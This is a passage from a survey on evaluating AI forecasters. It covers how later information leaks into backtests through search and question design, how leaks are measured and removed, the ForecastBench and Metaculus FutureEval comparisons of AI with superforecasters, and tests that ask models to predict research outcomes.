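The simplest cause is that people update pages. For the North Korean question, Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's price history for a share. The page keeps its old date in the search index while its table grows every day, so a model can look up the share price it has to predict.

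Later information can also appear on the page around an unchanged article. Another result for the North Korean question was a 2016 article that contained nothing new, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Some pages show the wrong date, so a tester who checks the date on each page can still let later information through. One question, which opened in November 2021, asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024. Google returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

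Finally, a model can learn from what a page leaves out. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. A search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war, so a model could infer that the answer was no.

Pages have more time to change after an early cutoff. Of Google's results for questions from 2021, 46% contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

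#### How the ranking leaks

Even if every page is old and unchanged, the choice of pages in search results can reveal what became important later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports a search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on the Electoral College, although the attack on the US Capitol did not happen until January 6, 2021. Such results give a model a hint about later events, and a filter that checks pages one at a time will not detect it.

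These examples are suggestive but not proof, since nobody can run the 2018 version of Google to compare. Researchers can, however, record search results now and repeat the search later. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded results in September 2026 for open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people trade contracts on future events. After the events, they reran the same queries for 60 questions, with and without each search service's date filter. The model Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the recorded results and from the filtered ones.

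| Search results | Outcome all but stated, no filter | Outcome all but stated, date filter | Brier score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, after the events | 87% of questions | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, after the events | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper (Google results), after the events | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

The Brier score was 0.224 with the search results Tavily returned before the events. The same check flagged those results for 10% of questions, mostly because the deciding fact was already public or the checking model made a mistake.

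Exa's filter was ineffective because it let through undated results, which made up 61% of the total. Dropping every undated page would be safer, but it would leave only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues recorded. Of those, 6.7% had a date later than the day of the search. These were typically previews of sports matches. They carried the date of the match, and the result would later replace their text.

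### Leaks in the questions

A model that cannot search may still work out the answer from the question, or from the fact that the question is in the test.

#### Questions that have already resolved

A backtest can include only questions with known answers, and this sometimes rules out one of the answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester could use that question in 2025 because she had died. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so any answer known by 2025 had to be "no". A model can answer the question correctly without any information about her health if it has the year of the test.

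Questions about whether something will happen by a distant deadline have the opposite problem. Suppose that in January 2024 someone writes 100 such questions with a deadline of 2030. Each event has a 20% chance of happening by the deadline and a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2025. A tester who keeps only the questions resolved by January 2026 will have about five, all answered "yes". On those questions, a forecaster who correctly said 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, while one who said "yes" to everything gets a perfect 0.

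*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. It proposes using a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed either answer, which leaves fewer questions.

#### Questions written from the news

Some developers use language models to write questions from news articles that report the outcome. News articles mostly describe things that happened, so the answer is too often "yes". One question in *Daily Oracle*, a benchmark of this kind, asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero, but the answer was "yes". Another asked whether a recall of apple juice would reach 133,500 cases, a number nobody would have chosen without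 knowing the outcome.

News coverage also leaves out things that people could reasonably have asked about. If a company closes early in 2025, few articles will discuss its revenue that autumn, so a question about that revenue, whose answer is zero, never enters the set.

One way to look for such clues with little compute is to train a weak model on the questions alone. Paleka and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model from 2021 that predates the outcomes, and gave it no documents. After training on earlier questions, it correctly answered up to 80% of *Daily Oracle*'s later four-option questions, compared with 25% for guessing. When they regenerated the questions with a newer model and better instructions, it still got 55%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and the prediction site Manifold, it got 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its success may be legitimate,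 since a classifier can learn that certain kinds of event usually happen, but a score of 80% is hard to explain without clues in the wording.

#### Wording and selection

Sometimes the question contains the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) notes that over 40% of the questions selected for the *OpenForesight* data set contained the answer before its developers edited them. Background details can also reveal later information, as the enrolment figure did in Fezzi's cancer trials.

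Testers can also leak the answer by choosing questions according to the available evidence. *Hindcast*, a backtest that uses old Reddit posts, keeps only markets where the posts strongly supported the side that later won. Suppose posts favour the right side in 70 of 100 markets. A model that always follows the posts would be right 70% of the time across all 100 markets, but it would be right every time if the tester kept only those 70.

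Wang and colleagues try to prevent this in their own benchmark, FABench, by setting thresholds with a fixed rule. One question, dated 1 July 2026, asks whether British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the first published figure for the previous quarter. The threshold cannot depend on the outcome, because the number was public before the forecast date. However, the models that wrote questions for the first release could see some of the outcomes.

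### Finding leaks in a model's reasoning

A tester can also look for later information in the reasons that a model gives for its forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, developed a method that estimates how much of a forecast depends on such information:

1. A language model splits the written reasoning into claims, each a single statement that someone could check.
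2. The system finds out when each claim became public. Definitions are always safe, and claims that state the outcome or its consequences are always leaks. For most other claims, a model checks whether the stated date is plausible, and the system searches for the earliest reliable source if it is not. If a date is vague, the system assumes the latest possible day, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.
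3. The forecasting model answers again with different subsets of the claims, which shows how much each one affects the forecast.

The third step uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. A claim's Shapley value *φ* is the average change in the forecast when it is added, taken over every order in which the claims could appear. If *ℓ* is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other, the leaked share of the reasoning is

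Σ |*φ*| *ℓ* / Σ |*φ*|.

Suppose a clean claim always moves the forecast by 0.1 and a leaked claim always moves it by 0.4. If half of the claims are leaked, the leaked share is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 80%. Exact calculation requires a forecast for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of *n* claims, so for long explanations the system tests only a sample of the subsets.

One question asked whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, using only information from before 1 September 2018. The model Qwen3.5-35B made seven claims. Three described events in August, including the tweet and the start of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Three described a settlement with the SEC, which the model dated to August but which came on 29 September. The seventh mentioned Musk's $20 million fine, which answered the question. The leaked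 share was 46%, and the claim about the fine had the largest effect. The false dates show why a tester can't rely on the dates a model gives.

#### Removing the leaked claims

Zhang and colleagues also built a repair system, TimeSPEC. It drafts a forecast with date-filtered search and checks the claims for leaks. If it finds any, it discards them, searches again with different queries, writes a new explanation and checks that too. Finally, a model makes the forecast from only the question and the claims that passed.

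They tested it with three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' training cutoffs. Compared with date-filtered search alone, the repair cut the leaked share by 83% to 89%. For Qwen3.5-35B, the share fell from 13.1% to 1.8%. Brier scores worsened by only 0.003 to 0.015.

Another 827 questions resolved after every model's cutoff, so any leak had to come from the search. With date-filtered search alone, the leaked share was 17–19%. The repair reduced it to 3–4%.

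The loss in accuracy depended on the task. The next table compares date-filtered search with the full repair for Qwen3.5-35B. Each task has its own accuracy measure, and higher is better.

| Task | Accuracy, search only | Leaked share | Accuracy, repaired | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court rulings | 0.835 | 32.5% | 0.818 | 5.9% |
| Basketball players' salaries | 0.889 | 61.7% | 0.695 | 12.8% |
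| Ranking of share returns, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.724 | 73.3% | 0.613 | 12.2% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as skill that the model never had. This is plausible for the shares, because nobody could have planned for the pandemic on 1 December 2019. Court rulings depend largely on older precedents, so a model needs later information much less to predict them. But the repair may also discard useful evidence, and the remaining leaks may still affect predictions. In one case, the model ranked five healthcare companies perfectly, with the vaccine maker Moderna first. A simpler repair without search removed three claims about the pandemic and Moderna's vaccine but left in one about a "vaccine development catalyst", and the new ranking only swapped the last two companies.

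A more basic limit is that the method checks only what the model writes. The model that makes the final forecast still has memories of later outcomes in its weights, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that the forecast can draw on them even when the explanation never mentions later events. The repair and the measurement also use the same types of claim and similar date checks, so a leak that gets past one may get past the other.

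### Frozen snapshots and screened searches

The safest way to stop leaks through search is to save the results before the outcome exists. Tao and colleagues did this for 150 questions, searching every two days for two weeks. Each page was certainly public on the day they saved it, whatever date it shows. The saved results also preserve the search ranking. The searches cost only about $130, but someone has to plan them in advance.

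A model tested on a snapshot of saved search results can use only what the original searches found, so its score depends on those searches as well as on the model. Tao and colleagues examined the cases where models did much worse than the market and found that the most common cause was a public fact missing from the saved results. Switching the search service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models they compared.

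Later information can still affect a search of saved pages if a live search engine ranks them. Wang and colleagues point out that *BTF-2*, another backtest, orders its saved pages by current Google results, so later events can push a page to the top. Testers should also check the saved pages for later information. *LEAP* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, reports that a check of page dates and of phrases that reveal the answer found no leaks. Such a check could still miss a page with a wrong date and no obvious wording, such as one with an unannounced correction to a table.

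FABench requires no advance planning because it uses an archive that others collected for general purposes. For the July 2026 questions, the archive contains about 20 million news pages and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles. A simple keyword search ranks them using only text from before the forecast date. The archive lacks many company and government websites, so FABench can add live search results after a language model screens each page. That model receives neither the question nor the answer, and judges only whether the text was public by the forecast date.

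The screening cost about $1,200 and withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When the same model reviewed a sample of 3,087 pages more carefully, it found only 14 leaks that it had let through, although it may have missed others both times. Reviewing pages one by one also can't correct the ranking of the live search results.

The archive is a useful comparison because its pages cannot contain later news. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from 0.209 without search to 0.180 with the archive alone, which shows that search helps even without leaks. With screened web search alone, the score was 0.174. The small extra gain could come from leaks or from legitimate pages that the archive lacks.

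Chai and colleagues also screen live pages, but their filter uses the correct answer to decide what to remove. On 61 past questions, it lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that drop may come from removing legitimate evidence. Wang and colleagues mention an award forecast, published two days before the announcement, that the filter blocked because it was right. Filtering can also make a test too easy. If a page contained a misleading report before its editors added the outcome, removing the page also removes a report that might have misled the model at the time.

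Chai and colleagues tested whether their filtered backtest reflects real forecasting by comparing its scores with scores on *FutureX*, a live benchmark. The correlation was 0.92, but it is based on 11 runs of five methods in one week. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting, says it is still unclear whether backtests reflect live performance across financial tasks.

Prospective questions avoid all of these leaks, since even the question writer does not know the outcome. But evaluators have to wait for the outcomes, and they need a new set of questions each time, which makes scores from different weeks hard to compare. A model can also still copy other people's forecasts. For example, people had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons.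 A model that finds and repeats the market's probability will score as well as the market without forecasting anything itself.

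## Forecasting tournaments on events that have not happened yet

In a forecasting tournament, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. This is the cleanest kind of temporal holdout, because the organisers don't need to find a model's effective cutoff or filter its web searches by date.

Two tournaments compare AI systems with expert human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which measures AI against superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which bots compete with professional forecasters.

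### One question from creation to score

ForecastBench publishes 500 questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes each round as 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Software creates the dataset questions by filling templates with figures from public sources such as ACLED (a database of political violence), FRED (US economic data), Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

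One dataset question in the round of 28 September 2025 asked about riots in the Philippines. Would there be more in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the previous 360 days? Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, give the timetable, which works like this for the riots question:

1. On 18 September, software picks the question from a large bank. Forecasters will receive the riot count as it stood at about this date.
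2. At the start of 28 September, the institute publishes the question. Teams have until the end of that day to submit a probability.
3. A day later, the institute publishes everyone's forecasts, so nobody can quietly change one.
4. After 14 days, the institute begins to resolve the questions with the nearest dates. The riots question has to wait until 27 December.
5. If a team said 0.3 and riots did not increase, its Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09. The institute then adjusts this for the difficulty of the question.

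A question can meet the date condition and still be nearly settled. Another question in the same round was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel between 2 June and 30 September. Only two days of that period remained when forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

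A new system enters the main leaderboard 50 days after it first submits forecasts, because the institute found that estimating accuracy reliably takes about that long. A preliminary leaderboard shows results sooner but covers only dataset questions.

### The Brier Index and the difficulty adjustment

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used a rescaled score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

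Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)).

Perfect foresight gives an index of 100, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives 50. A mean Brier score of 0.09 gives 70. An index of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right. A forecaster who gives 0.51 to every event that happens and 0.49 to every event that doesn't is always on the right side of 0.5, but has an index of only 51.

The square root slightly weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 gets a better expected score by saying 1. Kučinskas and colleagues first overlooked this and corrected their post after readers pointed it out. The problem shrinks quickly with more questions. The best strategy is already very close to honest reporting with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds.

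Adjusting for question difficulty matters more, because the systems don't all answer the same questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven models and found that the question explained 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, while the model explained 0.5%.

For dataset questions, ForecastBench assumes that

score = forecaster effect + question effect + error.

It estimates both effects from all the forecasts together. The adjusted score is the raw score minus the question effect, plus the average question effect. In this small example, each forecaster answers two of three questions:

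| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Forecaster B | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both answered question 2, where B scored 0.05 worse, so B's forecaster effect is 0.05 higher. A scored 0.10 worse on question 2 than on question 1, and B scored 0.10 worse on question 3 than on question 2, so each question was 0.10 harder than the one before. Only the differences between question effects matter, so they can be set to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which average 0.15. After the adjustment, A scores 0.15 on each question and B scores 0.20. The gap between their average scores falls from 0.15 to 0.05, which is the gap on question 2. Real scores don't fit the equation exactly, so it needs an error term.

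The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). If the price was 0.70 and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 0.80 has a raw score of 0.04 and beats the market by 0.05. The leaderboard averages the difficulty-adjusted scores for each kind of question, weights the two averages equally and converts the result to the index.

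Subtracting each question's difficulty doesn't equalise how much a forecaster can gain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the others gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10. The adjustment would leave the second forecaster ahead, even though the first predicted every rare event correctly.

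### The parity result of July 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. Extending the trend in a straight line, they expected models to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', but that was a backtest. On the live leaderboard of 20 April 2026, the superforecasters still led the best AI system by 70.9 to 67.9.

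That system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it gives a final probability.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The *p*-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. High values mean that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show it either, because a modest lead for the superforecasters could also produce a *p*-value of 0.14.

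Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. The institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison as evidence that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

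### Metaculus FutureEval

In FutureEval, humans and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that 173 bots forecast 297 questions in the spring tournament, between January and April. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

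Metaculus then compared two teams. The human team was the ten professionals, and the bot team was the ten bots with the best results on the questions the professionals had not answered. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If *p*(bots) and *p*(pros) are the probabilities that the teams gave to the outcome that occurred, the head-to-head score on such a question is

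100 × ln(*p*(bots) / *p*(pros)).

A negative score means that the professionals did better. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 and the professionals gave it 0.9, the bots score −11.8. Because the score is logarithmic, confident mistakes lower it severely. If the bots gave the actual outcome 0.01 and the professionals gave it 0.10, the bots score −230.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
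|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the *p*-value) |

Through 2024 and the first half of 2025, the bots made no clear progress against the professionals. By spring 2026 they had nearly caught up. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins, so the averages were close.

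In the summer 2026 tournament, the ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports a two-sided *p*-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, so the lead could easily be noise. On a yes-or-no question, a 0.26-point lead is equivalent to the bots giving the true outcome a probability about 0.3% lower in relative terms, such as 0.798 instead of 0.800. But the confidence interval is wide enough that either side could have a real advantage of several points.

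The best individual humans remained ahead of the bots, but the number of professionals who beat every bot fell from nine of ten in spring to four of ten in summer. Combining bots helps only if they are good. In spring, the team of ten bots did better against the professional team than the top bot alone, which scored −4.51, but in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### The dispute over parity

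#### A human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench's 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objected that ForecastBench was comparing improving machines with old forecasts by people who had worked mostly alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. An earlier Good Judgment post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, said that about eight superforecasters answered each question on average, while even a basic commission from the company uses at least 16.

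The institute uses the difficulty adjustment to compare forecasters who answered none of the same questions. On dataset questions, the adjustment relies on a chain in which some models answered the same questions as the superforecasters, later models answered the same questions as those models, and so on. Errors can build up along the chain, and the institute says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

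Market questions don't need a chain, because the price measures their difficulty directly. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters got a favourable mix of prices. Correcting for the mix changed their average lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This comparison still assumes that markets in 2024 were as hard to beat as markets in 2026.

Readers can also mistake a change in the scale for a change in skill. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market were the same. It fell because the leaderboard adds the average difficulty back before it calculates the index, and that average had risen by 37%. Index values from different dates can't be compared.

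FutureEval does not use the frozen baseline. In July, Good Judgment cited FutureEval as evidence that humans still led "by a large margin", but the spring result, which Metaculus published in September, was much closer.

#### Many attempts by machines

When hundreds of systems are compared with a few humans, some systems will rank high by luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did. Each *p*-value in the July report tests one system and doesn't account for the leaders having been picked from a large field.

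Metaculus handles this better by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and scoring it on another, so a bot that was lucky on the first set is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second. The ranking of individuals lacks this protection, but the large number of bots makes the humans' result more impressive. In spring, none of the 173 bots beat the best professional, even though each had a chance to do so by luck.

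#### Questions that favour data lookup

Good Judgment argues that dataset questions suit language models because they come with long historical records and clear base rates. Developers have also been able to study the templates since 2024, while the templates were new to the superforecasters. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The market questions resolved so far also tend to have short horizons.

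The institute agrees that dataset questions may give AI an advantage, so it gave special weight to Cassi's result on market questions. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that fast research is a real forecasting skill. De Neufville, who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

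This argument seems right as a defence of the forecasts, since a user who wants an accurate probability doesn't care how the system got it. But accepting it also means accepting much of Good Judgment's point about what the score measures. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others, which suggests that gathering information is a large part of the skill.

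#### Market prices in the prompt

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus asked how many forecasters add information to the market price. The August 2026 analysis covers 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus calculated the average difference between the entry's Brier score and the market's, then randomly resampled the entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

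Two came close: a Cassi entry from May 2026, with a lead of 0.0220 (*p* = 0.004), and the superforecasters, with a lead of 0.0173 (*p* = 0.017). About two such results would be expected by chance, because 90 of the entries could plausibly have had no real edge in either direction. Dominus still thinks it fair to take these two at face value, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is weak for Cassi, because the institute named it in July for ranking so high on market questions, and many of the same forecasts went into the August test.

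The test is also slightly harsher than a comparison with the price forecasters saw in the prompt, because it uses the price on the day of the deadline, which had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price in the prompt. Copying the price in the prompt would give an index of 70.93, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, about three quarters, scored no higher than that.

Plain models depend heavily on the price. The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Without tools or the price, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always answering 0.5. Adding the price raised it to 68.1, still below the score for copying the price.

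Copying the market's price can't explain ranking above the market, though, because a forecaster who submits that price gets no credit for beating it. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right". *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint covering 25 ForecastBench rounds, found that superforecasters added far more information to the price than frontier models did. But it has only one round of human forecasts, and Dominus's interval for the superforecasters' lead runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

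Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* backtest of Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. The system wrote before one decision that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast can't show whether they were better calibrated than the market or just more confident.

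FutureEval gives the better evidence that bots can do more than copy human forecasts, because the bots could not see what the professionals predicted. A bot could still look for a market price on a similar question elsewhere.

### How close forecasting comes to discovery

A tournament rules out recall of the outcome, but its questions give forecasters little chance to propose ideas of their own. Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil and Raynaud's disease could have become a tournament question in 1986, asking whether a controlled trial would find that fish oil delays attacks. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.7 might have shown good judgement about blood flow and about how often such trials succeed. But the question would have supplied the idea of using fish oil, which was Swanson's achievement.

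The company Good Judgment says that no current benchmark tests how well models decide what to ask. In its own informal trials, language models relied on data that did not exist, wrote ambiguous rules for settling questions and missed the political context.

Most tournament questions depend on base rates and current news. Metaculus prompts the models in its own bots to consider the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for predicting car deliveries or stock-market filings, but discoveries often break with what people expected. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of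 open problems in mathematics.

A forecast comes closer to scientific reasoning when it depends on how something works, such as how a vaccine would affect an epidemic. This is hard to test with real events because they can't be rerun, so in *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) test models on simulated worlds instead. They pause a simulation, give the model a report on its state and ask what will happen next. Then they run the simulation forward 1,000 times with different random numbers to estimate the true probability *q*. A forecast *p* receives a penalty of (*p* − *q*)², the part of the Brier score that a better forecaster could have avoided.

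In the strategy game *Freeciv*, the best of 24 models had an average loss of 0.103 on questions whose true probability lay between 5% and 95%. Forecasts based on how often similar events happened in other games had a lower loss, 0.074. Lee and colleagues also revealed a fact about the game's future and asked for a new forecast. When the fact mattered, the models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In a simulated epidemic without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models did better than a standard set of equations for the spread of disease, even though the report described the disease's parameters.

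These results may understate what the models can do, because Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting whenever they could choose one. More capable models also did better on most tasks. Still, the models had trouble when the answer depended on how an unfamiliar world worked and they could not look up the news or a market price.

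## Predicting the outcome of research that is described to the model

In some temporal holdouts, a model reads a description of research and predicts the outcome. It may use an experiment's methods to predict what the researchers found, predict which of two techniques worked better, or predict when a described advance will appear. These predictions depend more on knowing how things work than most tournament questions do.

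### Picking the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, an early test of this kind. Neuroscientists changed the results in 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* but kept the background and methods. Human experts saw both versions of an abstract and chose the one they thought was real. For the language models, Luo and colleagues counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and the 171 neuroscientists who took the test averaged 63.4%.

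To check for memorised abstracts, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorised passage is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for the models with public training data, the check gave much the same values for papers in the data as for papers outside it, so it could miss an abstract that a model had read once. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which is more reassuring.

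The high scores may be weak evidence of scientific reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, which suggests that statistical patterns in the wording are enough. Accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences with the altered result, so some of those patterns link methods to results. But the altered results may simply have fitted the surrounding text less well.

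### Which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model descriptions of two methods that an AI paper had compared, without the results. The model predicted which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The comparisons were real, so no results had to be invented. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method from after 1 June 2024, which the researchers used as the training cutoff for their main model, GPT-4.1.

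GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 51.9% of the pairs, and for 77.0% after fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 older pairs. Wen and colleagues call the first figure no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh. They asked every question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and gave credit only if the model picked the right idea both times, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

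On 45 pairs about language processing, the fine-tuned system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas, which best guards against it recalling results from its training data. It got 21 of 33 pairs right (63.6%), but the sample is so small that the 95% interval, about 47% to 78%, includes the 50% expected by chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas.

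More recent frontier models can do a related task without such training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight old competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. One proposal was to add a second model and average the two models' predictions. Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change. Bansal and colleagues could analyse 269 of the changes.

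| Model | *R*² | Direction of change right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

*R*² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, if predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks first achieves on average √*R*² of the gain that the best idea would bring. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.49, which corresponds to 70% of that gain. The models also underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

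The results came from new experiments, so no model could have memorised them, although the models may have read about which techniques won these competitions. The 82% probably overstates how well a model could choose between real proposals, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would make the score worse. Those ideas had to be plausible, but they may still be easier to spot than ideas that were meant to help and failed.

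Models' predictions are limited partly by a lack of knowledge about the particular set-up. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on over 2,600 records of AI experiments in nine research environments. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same environment raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. Adding this knowledge could help more than switching models.

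### Results in the natural and social sciences

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models' predictions in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts wrote 405 questions about experiments published after 31 March 2025, which Sehwag and colleagues describe as later than the models' training cutoffs. Of these questions, 40% were multiple-choice, 32% required a free-text answer and 28% required a number within an accepted range. The models could not search the web.

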